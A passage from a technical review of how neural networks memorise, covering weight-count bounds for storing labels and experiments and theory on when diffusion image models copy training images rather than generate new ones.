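Kajitsuka and Sato proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also store the next token for n sequences in about √n weights. A small sub-network turns each token into a number. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information across positions, averages these numbers to give each sequence its own identifying number. The lookup by Vardi and colleagues then finds the label. Sequence length barely affects the number of weights because the transformer uses the same weights at every position, whereas an ordinary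 network needs separate weights for each position just to read its input. The weights again need about √n bits each, or about n bits in total. To label every token in sequences of length ℓ, about √(ℓn) weights are enough.

### Trading width for depth

The √n construction is extremely deep and narrow, unlike the networks people train. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, worked out what other shapes can do. Let W be the width, the number of units in the widest layer, and L the number of hidden layers. For a fixed data dimension d, they construct networks that memorise n examples with

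W² L² log W of order n (log(1/δ) + log C)

If δ shrinks no faster than a power of n, and C grows no faster than one, this means that W × L has to be about √n, up to logarithmic factors. A fully connected network has about W²L weights, so for a given product W × L the number of weights is proportional to the width. For one million ten-way labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, the trade-off looks like this (the last column applies the counting bound):

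| Width | Depth | Weights | Least bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 332 |

A deeper network can store the same labels with fewer weights only if each weight is more precise. With 16-bit weights, the two deeper networks in the table cannot store all the labels.

Vardi and colleagues also built a version with limited depth L, which places many narrow networks side by side and has a width of about n/L² for n examples. For a million examples and ten layers, that is a width of 10,000. Yang and Yang's network needs a width of only about 100, because it reads several entries of the long integers in parallel. The two networks have about the same number of non-zero weights.

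They prove lower bounds by comparing the number of possible labellings with the number of distinct answer patterns that a network of a given shape can produce. When the data points are not too close together, these bounds match the construction up to logarithmic factors. The saving in weights disappears if examples can be exponentially close together. It also disappears if the labels are arbitrary real numbers, because n independent real outputs require about n adjustable weights at any depth.

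### Storing pictures and scores

To memorise its training data, an image generator has to store pictures, which take far more space than labels. If each of the d values in a picture takes 8 bits, then n arbitrary pictures take about 8nd bits. For 1,000 pictures of random pixels, each picture the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 24.6 million bits, or 768,000 weights of 32 bits. Photographs need less space, because their pixels are partly predictable from one another and a copy can be recognisable without being exact.

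A diffusion model that copies its training images must also output the right image for every noisy version of each one. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied the equivalent problem for classifiers, where the network must correctly label every point within a certain radius of each training example. They divide this radius by half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and call the result ρ. For n examples with d values each, about √n weights are still enough when ρ is below 1/(5n√d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, that threshold is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which allows practically no noise. At ρ = ½, some datasets need at least 768 units in the first hidden layer, and therefore about 2.4 million weights.

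The function that a copying diffusion model has to represent is the empirical score, which gets steeper as the noise falls. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for this. In one dimension, the slope of the score at x is

−1/σ² + v/σ⁴

where v is the variance of the clean example given the noisy value x. Take the earlier case with training points −1 and +1. Halfway between them, at x = 0, the two are equally likely and v = 1. The slope of the empirical score is therefore 112 at σ = 0.3 and 9,900 at σ = 0.1. The slope of the true score, for the Gaussian, is −0.92 and −0.99 at the same noise levels. For larger training sets, the steepest slope grows at least in proportion to 1/σ⁴ once the noise is small compared with the distances between examples. The reason is that the function has to switch abruptly from one training example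 to the next, and more examples mean more places where it switches.

A theorem in the same paper gives sizes of ReLU networks that can approximate the two scores with error ε, where the permitted error also grows as the noise falls. For the empirical score, about n log⁴(1/ε) weights are enough. For the true score, about (1/ε)^(d/2β) weights are enough regardless of n, up to logarithmic factors, where β measures how smooth the real distribution is.

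The theorem gives network sizes that are large enough but does not rule out smaller ones, so it does not prove the abstract's claim that the network must grow with the dataset. A smaller network may be possible, since 2n + d weights were known to be enough for storing labels before a later construction used only √n. The counting bound supports the abstract's claim more firmly, because at a fixed precision per weight, a network that can copy any n pictures must grow in proportion to n.

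The network size the theorem gives for the true score is also compact only in a limited sense, since it is 10^768 weights for ε = 0.1, β = 2 and d = 3,072. The theorem therefore cannot explain how real networks learn the score of photographs, which must have much more structure than smoothness alone.

### From existence to training

Nearly all of these constructions set the weights by hand. Training instead starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether it can memorise n examples with far fewer than n weights. Lower bounds still apply to training, because no training procedure can find a function that the network cannot represent.

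Even for a fixed design, a network's measured capacity depends on how thoroughly its training settings are tuned. Basareh and colleagues first tuned only the learning rate and batch size of their transformers. When they also tuned other settings, such as weight decay, narrower transformers could store the larger sets of facts.

Memorisation capacity is also a worst-case measure, because it requires the network to fit every possible dataset of size n. Some datasets are much easier to fit, such as a thousand copies of one photograph, which count as n = 1,000 but take no more storage than one copy. A network too small to memorise every dataset of size n may therefore still copy part or all of a real one.

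A network large enough to copy its training data does not have to do so, since training may stop well short of the minimum of the loss. *Provable Separations* shows the influence of training in experiments on mixtures of eight Gaussians. With 3,200 examples, wide networks with light weight decay copied heavily, while suitably stronger weight decay prevented copying and improved generalisation.

Removing weights from a trained network had a smaller effect. The same paper trained a diffusion transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed the fifth of its attention heads that mattered least at low noise, and trained it further. The copy fraction fell from 73.8% to 68.6%. Removing a random fifth of the heads lowered it slightly more, to 66.9%, but made the images worse. The network evidently had more capacity than it needed for copying, since it still copied most of the time without a fifth of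 its heads.

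## How the switch from copying to generalising was measured in image models

Counting arguments give an upper limit on how much a network of a given size can store. To find out how much networks store in practice, researchers trained many of them on datasets of different sizes, generated images from each one and counted how many were copies of training images.

### GANs and autoencoders

Before diffusion models became popular, researchers were already asking when image models copy their training data. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from training images. The generator never receives a training image, but if both networks had unlimited capacity it would still end up copying, because a perfect discriminator can reject everything except the training set. In 2021, Feng, Guo and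 colleagues studied copying in GANs in *When Do GANs Replicate? On the Choice of Dataset Size*.

A variational autoencoder compresses each example into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the example from it. It also assigns an approximate probability to any example. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* builds its memorisation score from such probabilities:

score of xᵢ = (average log-probability of xᵢ when xᵢ is in the training set) − (the same average when xᵢ is left out)

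With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that training on the example makes it ten times as probable. Computing the score exactly would require leaving out each example in turn, which takes at least 50,000 training runs for 50,000 examples. The paper instead splits the data into K parts and trains K models, each without one part. With K = 10, nine models train on each example and the tenth does not. The procedure can be repeated several times to average out chance.

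The score shows which examples a model depends on, but not the dataset size at which copying stops. Studies of diffusion models mostly counted copies among the generated images instead.

### Generalising as a failure to memorise

In *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) proposed that a diffusion model either memorises or generalises, but not both. They contrasted this with benign overfitting in supervised learning, where a model can memorise its training data and still generalise. In Gu and colleagues' summary of the hypothesis, a diffusion model generalises because it fails to memorise, which happens when the dataset is large relative to the network's width. Yoon and colleagues also suggested that the split can occur class by class, so that one network might copy its training images of trucks while making new images of cats.

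The hypothesis concerns n and p together, so testing it requires varying both.

### The largest dataset a network still copies

Gu and colleagues defined effective model memorisation as the largest training-set size n at which the average copy fraction is at least 90%. This value depends on the data source, the network and the training procedure. They assume that adding images from the same source never raises the copy fraction, so they can estimate the value by training on a series of dataset sizes, finding the two neighbouring sizes whose copy fractions fall on either side of 90%, and interpolating between them.

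Their default network was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, with skip connections that carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. They trained on CIFAR-10 without the usual flipped or shifted versions of the images, which would have made it unclear what counts as a copy. They ran 40,000 epochs, ten times as many as Karras and colleagues. Chance had little effect in the two settings they repeated with three random seeds, where the copy fraction varied by less than 0.2 percentage points.

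The design by Karras and colleagues, with about 56 million parameters, produced no copies at any point in training on all 50,000 images. With 20,000 or 10,000 images it produced almost none, and with 5,000 or 2,000 the copying was noticeable.

Gu and colleagues then kept the network and training procedure fixed and shrank the pictures in CIFAR-10 and in FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. The last column below shows the boundary multiplied by the number of values per picture.

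| Data | Picture size | d | Boundary n | n × d (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 × 8 | 192 | about 8,000 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 × 16 | 768 | just over 4,000 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 | 3.1 |
| FFHQ | 16 × 16 | 768 | 8,000–10,000 | 6.1–7.7 |
| FFHQ | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 4,000 | 12.3 |
| FFHQ | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 500–1,000 | 6.1–12.3 |

Within each collection, d varies sixteenfold, but n × d varies only about twofold. This is roughly what we would expect if the network could store a fixed amount of image data.

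Storage space in the weights does not by itself explain how many pictures a network can copy. The widest network in the study had 219 million parameters, and the parameter count grows with the square of the width, so the default network had about 35 million. At 32 bits each, these take up 1.1 billion bits, while a thousand uncompressed CIFAR-10 pictures take up 24.6 million, about 2% as much. The network stopped copying reliably well before the pictures could have filled its weights, so the limit must come from the function it has to represent or from how well training finds that function.

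### Wider and deeper networks

Widening the network steadily raised the boundary between copying and generalising. At 2.5 times the default width, the network had about six times as many parameters, and the boundary rose from about 1,000 training images to about 5,000. The boundary therefore grew somewhat more slowly than the number of parameters.

Gu and colleagues also varied the network's depth, using from 2 to 12 residual blocks (blocks that add their output to their input) at each resolution. The boundary between copying and generalising rose up to 6 blocks and then fell. With 12 blocks the network had 138 million parameters, about four times the default, but its boundary was only between 1,000 and 2,000 images.

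Lack of expressivity cannot explain the fall, because an added residual block can pass its input on almost unchanged, so a deeper network can represent almost everything a shallower one can. The constructions by Yang and Yang even use depth to store more examples per weight. Training evidently did not find those solutions, and Gu and colleagues mention that still deeper networks may fail to train at all. Two networks with the same p can therefore have quite different boundaries on a phase diagram.

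Small design choices also affected how often a U-Net copied. The network takes the noise level as an input, and replacing one standard encoding of it with another clearly lowered the copy fraction. When trained on the same 1,000 images, the default network copied more than 90% of the time and a close relative called NCSN++ about 45%. Gu and colleagues removed all but one of the default network's nine skip connections, and it still copied more than 90% of the time as long as the remaining one worked at full resolution.

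More varied training images reduced copying only a little. A thousand images from two CIFAR-10 classes gave a copy fraction of 94.6%, and a thousand from five classes gave 92.3%. Mixing in dogs from ImageNet, which has 123 subclasses of dog, lowered the boundary for CIFAR-10 dogs only slightly.

Weight decay had almost no effect up to 0.001 but a drastic one at higher values. At 0.05, the copy fraction for 2,000 images fell from 60.9% to 0.03%, but FID rose from 14 to 52. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because copying lowers FID against the training set. Still, an FID of 52 suggests poor images, and a network that produces poor images has not generalised. Effective model memorisation measures only when copying ends, so it cannot distinguish this outcome from generalisation.

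### Labels that carry no information

Many image generators receive a label, such as "dog", along with the noise. Gu and colleagues found that labels increase copying. With 5,000 training images, 9% of the samples were copies when the model had no labels, and 23% were copies when it had the true class labels. They guessed that this was because the labels describe the images, but when they assigned the ten labels at random, the copy fraction stayed about the same.

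Copying rose sharply with the number of labels. With 5,000 images and 1,000 random labels, over 90% of the samples were copies. When every image had its own label, 99.7% were. In the most extreme run, the Karras design was trained for 12,000 epochs on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with a unique label. More than 65% of its samples were copies, while the same design without labels produced none.

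The exact memorising denoiser explains much of this. Given a label, its best output is the softmax average over only the training images with that label. With 1,000 random labels and 5,000 images, each average covers about five images, which are easier to tell apart than 5,000. With one image per label, the best output is that image, whatever the noisy input. The empirical score is so steep because the output switches abruptly between training images at low noise, and the network no longer has to reproduce those switches. It still has to store as many images, but the function that retrieves them is much simpler.

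A network trained with labels on 5,000 images in ten classes had a copy fraction of 23%. If it had learned each class separately, it would have behaved like ten networks trained on 500 images each, and its copy fraction would have been above the 92% that Gu and colleagues measured for 1,000 images. The fraction was presumably lower because all ten classes share the same weights.

The run with 50,000 unique labels is the best evidence in the study against the simplest version of the argument from size. Only the labelled network copied, although the ratio of data to parameters was almost the same with and without labels (the layer that processes the labels adds some parameters). The unlabelled network therefore evidently had the capacity to memorise much of CIFAR-10, even though it produced no copies.

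Gu and colleagues found it striking that an image classifier with fewer than 25 million parameters can nearly memorise ImageNet's 1.28 million images, while the 56-million-parameter generator cannot memorise 50,000. The two are not directly comparable, because the classifier stores only labels, about 13 million bits in all, while the generator would have to store pictures, about 1.2 billion bits before compression.

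They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which had already trained on billions of images, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. When they adjusted all the weights on 400 photographs and named the class in the prompt, 46.9% of the samples were copies. With 2,000 photographs, 0.2% were copies. They also tried LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. The model copied more when these matrices were larger, but even the largest gave only 8.8% copies on the 400 photographs. Pretraining on a huge dataset therefore does not prevent a model from copying a small one, but limiting the number of adjustable weights reduces the copying.

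### Watching the error instead of the copies

For face photographs, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used a single network size and varied only n, by a factor of ten at each step. Their network was also a U-Net, with three blocks in each half, but it had to infer the noise level from the image.

Networks trained on 1 or 10 images copied their training data. Their squared error on training images fell in proportion to the noise variance, but their error on test images was large and hardly changed with the noise. A network that has stored one face returns that face, and its difference from another person's face doesn't depend on the noise. With 1,000 training images, the test error began to fall at low noise, where the input already shows most of the face and the network can reproduce it.

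The agreement they found between networks trained on disjoint sets of faces also appeared with bedroom photographs and with a second network design.

Agreement between two denoisers matters because the denoiser determines the distribution of the samples. Kadkhodaie and colleagues make this precise with an inequality:

distance between the real and the learned distribution ≤ ∫ (error of the network − smallest possible error) σ⁻³ dσ

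The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the integral runs over all noise levels. The factor σ⁻³ gives an excess error at σ = 0.1 a thousand times the weight of the same excess at σ = 1. The inequality implies that a network with a nearly perfect denoiser at every noise level has learned nearly the right distribution. The smallest possible error is unknown for photographs, so the inequality does not give a numerical bound for faces.

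Because the number of training images increased in tenfold steps, the experiment locates the switch only roughly, between 100 and 100,000 images. It also does not show how the switch depends on p.

### Images that are neither copies nor new

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, varied n much more finely. They trained 38 networks on each of four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, and 64-by-64-pixel photographs of churches (LSUN-Church). Following Yoon and colleagues, they started at n = 500 and doubled it to find the approximate range over which copying fell, then trained 30 networks at evenly spaced values of n across that range. For CIFAR-10, the range was 2,000 to 16,000 images.

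From each network they generated four times as many images as it had trained on, and sorted them by two distances:

- A sample is memorised if it nearly matches a training image.
- A sample is spurious if it matches no training image but nearly matches another generated sample.
- A sample is generalised if it matches neither.

One spurious image was an aeroplane with a large wing that no training image had. Another was a shirt with one sleeve, from a network trained on many shirts with two sleeves or none.

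As n grew, the share of memorised samples fell and the share of generalised samples rose. Spurious samples appeared during this transition, rose to a small peak and then disappeared. For CIFAR-10, they peaked at about 4% of all samples, at n = 5,862.

The size and position of the peak are both somewhat uncertain. When Pham and colleagues generated eight times as many images as they had trained on, the 4% rose to about 6%. This is expected, because an image that the network makes once in 50,000 attempts will seldom appear twice among 23,000 samples, and the test then counts it as new. The researchers also set the distance thresholds by hand, separately for each dataset size, after looking at histograms and sample images.

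To see the effect of p, they repeated the sweep with narrower networks:

| Data | Parameters (millions) | Spurious peak at n |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 | 2,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.7 | 5,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 27.4 | 4,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 109.7 | 6,086 |

In both collections the larger network switched at a larger n, as Yoon and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. But the peak did not move in proportion to model size. Four times as many parameters moved it by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and only 1.25 for the churches. Pham's 2026 thesis extends the comparison to text diffusion models with about 24, 135 and 384 million parameters, and there too the largest model needed a larger share of the data before it stopped memorising.

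The CIFAR-10 network with 35.7 million parameters is almost the same size as Gu and colleagues' default network, whose boundary was about 1,000. The two networks' boundaries differ nearly sixfold because one marks the first decline in copying and the other marks the peak of the spurious images, and because the training procedures differed.

### Copying as recall from memory

Pham and colleagues expected spurious images because of an analogy with associative memory, a type of network John Hopfield popularised in the 1980s.

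1. An associative memory stores patterns as the low points of an energy landscape. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version of it and moves downhill until it reaches the bottom of a basin.
2. If one stores too many patterns, the basins interfere. New low points appear that match none of the stored patterns, and the literature on associative memory calls them spurious states. There they are a defect.
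3. A modern kind, the dense associative memory, has the energy

   E(x) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(−β‖x − xᵢ‖²)

   where x₁, …, xₙ are the stored patterns and β controls how sharply the landscape separates them.
4. With β = 1/(2σ²), this is the landscape of a diffusion model that has reached the exact minimum of its loss. The gradient shows the match: the downhill direction at x is 2(D − x), where D is the memorising denoiser. Training examples therefore play the part of stored patterns, noise sets the sharpness, and generating an image is an attempt at recall.
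5. Recall succeeds while the network can hold all the patterns, and the output is a copy. Beyond its capacity, recall fails. The first failures are spurious states, and with still more data the separate basins merge into a continuous valley of new images.

The earlier example with training points −1 and +1 shows how a spurious state can arise. The low points satisfy x = tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 0.3 they lie almost exactly at −1 and +1, and at σ = 0.9 they have moved inwards to about −0.70 and +0.70. When σ is 1 or more, the only low point is at 0, which is not a training point.

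The example also exposes a gap in the argument. Generation ends at zero noise, where the only low points of the exact landscape are the training examples, however many there are. The formula in step 3 therefore never produces a spurious image as a final output and has no critical capacity at zero noise. Both must come from the limits of a real network. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a network able to learn the empirical distribution exactly, and that its prediction does not obviously carry over to finite networks. It plausibly does because a finite network cannot make the basins sharp enough and blends neighbouring ones, somewhat as the exact formula does at higher noise.

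An experiment with training points on a circle illustrated the sequence. With 2 points, the network's samples gathered at those points. With 9, some gathered at places where there was no training point. With 1,000, the samples spread around the whole circle, and the learned landscape looked like a circular valley, as the exact landscape does for infinitely many points.

In the image networks, the size of an image's basin, the set of starting points that lead to it, was measured by adding noise to a generated image, running the generation process from there, and recording the highest noise level from which the same image came back. Memorised images had the largest basins, spurious images smaller ones, and generalised images the smallest. This is weaker support for the analogy than it seems, because an image counts as spurious only if the network generates it repeatedly, which happens only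 if many starting points lead to it.

The steepness of the landscape around each image is a more independent check, and its results were mixed. Memorised images generally lay in the steepest places and generalised images in the flattest, but Pham reports that on CIFAR-10 the three kinds overlapped heavily throughout the switch. The evidence from Stable Diffusion is a few hand-picked images, which show that such cases may exist but not how common they are.

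### What a fixed training budget hides

All of these networks trained for a limited time. Bonnaire and colleagues found that good samples appear early in training and copies only later, so if a network makes no copies, its training may have ended before copying began.

The studies limited training in different ways. Gu and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, so each image came up 40,000 times whatever the size of the dataset, and a network trained on 5,000 images got five times as many steps as one trained on 1,000. Pham and colleagues fixed the number of steps. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained on each image about 32,000 times when the dataset had 2,000 images, but only 4,000 times when it had 16,000. Some of the decline in copying between those sizes must be due to each image being used fewer times.

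Shorter exposure cannot explain why the copy fraction in Gu and colleagues' sweep fell from 92% at n = 1,000 to 9% at n = 5,000. The number of training steps grew in proportion to n, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that the step at which copying begins does too. If copying depended only on when it begins, the copy fraction would have been about the same at every n. Either heavy copying takes much longer to develop than the first signs of it, by a factor that grows with n, or these networks were near a limit that more training would not have removed. The sweep's results are consistent with both explanations.

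The effect of width is similarly ambiguous. In Gu and colleagues' runs, wider networks copied more at every stage of training, which would happen if they could store more or if they merely learned faster.

Agreement between networks trained on disjoint sets also depends on training time. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis, describes two networks trained on disjoint sets of only 2,048 faces. Early in training they produced nearly identical images from the same noise, but after a certain step they diverged as each began to memorise its own set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' two networks, which had 100,000 faces each, might also have diverged with longer training.

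If a network copies 90% of the time at some n, a network of that design and size can copy that many images, and longer training would not change that conclusion. If it makes no copies, it might still do so with longer training. Each measured boundary is therefore a lower bound on the n beyond which no amount of training would lead to copying. Running every network until the answer is clear would take a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues needed about 120 hours on eight high-end GPUs to train on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 12,000 epochs, and the unlabelled network still made no copies.

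## How the boundary is calculated in models simple enough to solve

Experiments on U-Nets mix the effects of size, training time and design, and nobody can write down the function that a trained U-Net computes. Some theorists therefore study models simple enough that they can calculate the boundary with algebra. Buchanan and colleagues did this for a denoiser built from Gaussians by comparing the losses of two candidate solutions. George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, did it for a small neural network that has a frozen random layer and whose trained weights they could solve for exactly.

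### A denoiser made of Gaussian parts

Buchanan and colleagues draw their data from a mixture of K Gaussians in d dimensions. To make each example, they pick one of the K centres at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of its d coordinates. The centres are far enough apart that it is usually possible to tell which one an example came from, despite the noise.

Their denoiser is the best denoiser for a mixture with M parts, where M need not equal K. Training adjusts the M centres μ₁, …, μ_M and one shared spread r:

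D(x) = (r² x + σ² Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ) / (r² + σ²)

The weights wᵢ are again a softmax of the squared distances from x to the centres, now divided by 2(r² + σ²). The denoiser has p = M × d + 1 parameters.

With M = K and the true centres and spread, this formula gives the best denoiser for the real distribution, which Buchanan and colleagues call the generalising denoiser. With M = n, a centre on every training example and r = 0, it gives the exact memorising denoiser. A denoiser with more than K parts can still generalise in principle, because a spare centre can move so far away that its weight vanishes.

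When M lies between K and n, it is hard to work out directly which solution training will find, because the loss has many points where training can settle without reaching the minimum. Buchanan and colleagues hypothesise that a trained denoiser with M parts copies if the best known way of copying with M parts has a lower training loss than the generalising denoiser.

The partially memorising denoiser represents copying. It is the exact memorising denoiser restricted to M of the n training examples, so its softmax average runs over only those M, and everything it generates is a copy of one of them. When M is small, its training and test losses are both high and nearly equal, so checking for a gap between them would not detect the copying.

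### Setting the two losses equal

The comparison takes four steps.

1. Subtract the lowest possible loss from both sides. The loss of any denoiser D equals the loss of the exact memorising denoiser plus the average squared distance between their outputs. This second term is the excess loss. In high dimensions, unless the noise is very strong, the memorising denoiser identifies the original example almost with certainty, so the excess loss is close to the average of ‖D(xᵢ + ε) − xᵢ‖².

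2. Find the excess loss of the generalising denoiser. It recognises the right centre and then has to estimate how far the example lies from it. Its best estimate leaves a squared error of s²σ²/(s² + σ²) in each value, so the total is d s²σ²/(s² + σ²).

3. Find the excess loss of the partially memorising denoiser. For the M stored examples the error is nearly zero. For the other n − M, the denoiser returns a stored example from the same part of the mixture, or a blend of several. Two random examples from one part differ by 2s² per value on average, and a blend of many lies near the centre, which is only s² away. The excess loss is therefore C(1 − M/n) d s², where C is between 1 and 2.

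4. Set the two equal and solve for M. Both sides contain d s², which cancels:

M* = n × (1 − σ² / (C(s² + σ²)))

Below M*, generalising has the lower loss, and above it copying does. With n = 200, s = 1 and C = 2, M* is about 192 parts at σ = 0.3, 150 at σ = 1 and 110 at σ = 3. When there is little noise, the input is already close to the original example, so the generalising denoiser makes only small errors. A copying denoiser then has to store nearly the whole training set to beat it.

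Training covers all noise levels and gives each a weight. This replaces σ²/(s² + σ²) with its weighted average. M* is still a fixed fraction of n, and that fraction does not depend on d or K. For a fixed spread and weighting, the boundary on a chart of M against n is therefore a straight line through the origin.

### The crossover in trained denoisers

To test the hypothesis, Buchanan and colleagues trained denoisers on 64 combinations of n (50 to 200), d (30 to 60) and K (3 to 12), with 20 values of M for each. With 200 examples, 50 dimensions and 12 true centres, the copy fraction rose from near zero to near one over a narrow range of M. The test loss stayed low until copying began. The parameters changed more gradually. As M grew, the learned spread shrank steadily even while the denoiser was still generalising, and it did not reach zero before the switch to copying was complete.

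Across the combinations, copies began to make up at least half of the samples near M = 0.8n, or 160 parts for 200 examples. On combinations left out of the fit, the mean squared error in M/n was below 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is a root-mean-square error below about 0.014, or fewer than three parts for 200 examples.

This accuracy comes partly from fitting, because Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights on the noise levels to make the predicted crossovers match the observed ones. Every choice of weights puts the predicted crossover at a fixed fraction of n, so the fit in effect selected a single number, 0.8. The held-out combinations confirm the theory's prediction that this fraction stays the same when n, d and K change, but they don't confirm its value.

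The actual training loss multiplies the squared error by 1/σ², which puts almost all the weight on the lowest noise level. With those weights, the formula would instead place the crossover at practically M = n. With equal weights on the noise levels used and C = 2, it would give 0.83n. The hypothesis requires only that some suitable weighting exists, and the theory doesn't explain why this weighting should differ from the one in the loss. In the swaps by Dodson and colleagues, only a middle range of noise levels affected copying, which makes it plausible that low noise matters less than the training loss implies.

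The starting point of training also matters. From random starting values, the loss was often at least eight orders of magnitude above its minimum, and the optimiser often failed. Buchanan and colleagues therefore started with every centre on a training example and a spread close to zero, so every run began by copying. The smaller denoisers moved away from copying and generalised, which is good evidence that training tends towards the generalising solution when that solution has the lower loss. The larger ones may have copied partly because they started by copying.

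The proof also applies to fewer cases than the experiment. It requires the M stored examples to include at least two from every part of the mixture, and a lemma guarantees this with high probability when M is at least (1 + log d) K log K. For d = 50 and K = 12 this threshold is about 146, and the crossover at 160 is above it. With n = 50 no M can reach the threshold, yet the straight line also fitted those cases.

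These results come from synthetic data and very small training sets. Buchanan and colleagues also tested images from Fashion-MNIST, which they shrank to 15 by 15 pixels and gave random colours. Denoisers trained on 100 of these images also switched sharply from generalising to copying, but the formula for M* does not cover this case, so the similarity to the synthetic results is only qualitative.

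### A network with a frozen random layer

A mixture denoiser has one slot per part, and each slot is the right shape to hold one training example. George and colleagues studied something closer to an ordinary neural network. It has two layers of weights, and they train only one of them:

output = A ϱ(W x / √d) / √F

A random-feature network estimates the score from a noisy example x, which has d values. A fixed random matrix W, of size F × d, turns x into F weighted sums, and a nonlinear function ϱ, such as a ReLU, turns each sum into a feature. A trained d × F matrix A then combines the features into the d values of the estimated score.

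Each of the d values in a data point comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best denoiser is then x/(1 + σ²), as in the earlier one-dimensional example. George and colleagues use a separate network for each noise level, with a small penalty λ on the size of the trained weights A. The loss is quadratic in A, so it has a single minimum, which they find directly with linear algebra. Their results therefore describe a network after unlimited training.

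They let n, d and F all grow to infinity while the ratios n/d and F/d stay fixed. In this limit the differences between random draws of W or the training set average out, and the errors depend only on the two ratios, the noise level, the penalty and the shape of ϱ.

The calculation is possible because, to compute the errors, one can replace each feature with a linear function of the input plus a remainder that behaves like independent random noise. The linear part is enough to express the correct denoiser. The network can copy because the F remainders, one per feature, differ from example to example, and the trained weights can use them to pick out a particular training example.

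### Copying fades when n exceeds the number of features

For each combination of ratios, George and colleagues obtain a small set of algebraic equations and solve it numerically. They first assume that the loss averages over all possible noise for every training example. When F and n are both much larger than d, their equations reduce approximately to a single quadratic:

c² + (F/n − 1 + κ) c − κ = 0

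Here c lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the share of each example's individual detail that the network leaves unfitted. The constant κ is a small positive number that shrinks with the noise and the penalty. Two results follow from c. The training error, measured so that a network with zero output gets 1, is about c/(c + σ²). For a new noisy input x, the network's denoiser is on average

D(x) ≈ c x / (c + σ²)

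If c = 1, this is the best denoiser, x/(1 + σ²). If c = 0, the network reconstructs its training examples with zero error, but for a new input it returns 0, the average of the whole distribution.

When κ is negligible, the quadratic gives c = 1 − F/n for F below n and c = 0 for F above n, so the boundary between the two cases is at F = n. A positive κ smooths the transition. With ReLU features, σ = 0.14 and λ = 0.001, κ is about 0.064, and c falls from 0.77 at F = n/4 to 0.22 at F = n and 0.02 at F = 4n.

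Counting equations gives the same result. Each of the d output values has its own F trained weights. To return the right value for n examples, those weights must satisfy n equations, and F unknowns can satisfy n arbitrary equations only if F is at least n. The model has F × d trained weights in total, so it needs at least one for each of the n × d numbers in the training set. For 1,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10, that is 3.1 million weights.

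### How many noisy versions of each example

A program cannot average over all possible noise, so it adds random noise to each example a finite number of times. George and colleagues included this number in their theory. They solved the case of a single fixed draw per example exactly, and simulated the cases between one draw and unlimited draws. In their simulations with d = 100, the results for one hundred draws per example were close to the formula for unlimited draws.

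Their formulas give the following errors for n = 20d at σ = 0.14, with ReLU features and λ = 0.001. The test error is the average squared difference per value between the learned and true scores, so a network that always outputs zero would have a test error of 1.

| Features | Training error, one draw | Test error, one draw | Training error, unlimited draws | Test error, unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
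| F = n/4 | 0.74 | 16 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| F = n | 0.05 | 220 | 0.91 | 39 |
| F = 4n | below 0.001 | 19 | 0.46 | 780 |

With one draw, the test error shows double descent and peaks at F = n. A single draw makes the problem ordinary regression, in which many functions fit the n noisy inputs once F exceeds n. Unlimited draws rule out this range of solutions, and the test error keeps rising as the network grows.

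Extra draws therefore have opposite effects on the two sides of the boundary. When F is below n, they average out the randomness in the answers, and the test error falls from 16 to 0.60. When F is above n, they teach the network to return to the training example from every direction, and the error rises from 19 to 780. The best error in the table is still mediocre, since a network that always outputs zero would get 1, but that error falls with more data.

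Ordinary training draws fresh noise at every step, so the number of noise draws per image grows with the number of epochs. Gu and colleagues trained their networks for 40,000 epochs, using about 40,000 noisy versions of each image, which is close to the unlimited case.

George and colleagues also tested whether high test error coincides with copying. They added moderate noise (σ = 0.47) to a training example, ran the generation process from that point 5,000 times, and applied the ratio test with a threshold of 1/3. With 50 draws per example, the copy fraction was high when n was below F and zero when n was above F. Because every run started close to a training example, the experiment shows that samples started there can return to the example, but not how often samples started from pure noise would reach one.

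In U-Nets of two sizes, trained on subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a set of noise draws fixed in advance, copying increased as the number of training images n fell relative to the number of parameters. In the large-network regime, it also increased with the number of noise draws. The threshold for counting a sample as a copy was 1/2, more lenient than the usual 1/3.

The formulas are exact only in the limit of infinite size. Their derivation replaces the features with linear functions plus noise, and George and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that individual networks stay close to the average. The simulations match the result, and Bonnaire and colleagues derived equivalent equations by a different method when they used the same network to study how long copying takes to appear.

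### Adding a caption or a low-resolution picture

*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends the random-feature calculation to generators that receive a different condition, such as a caption, with each training example.

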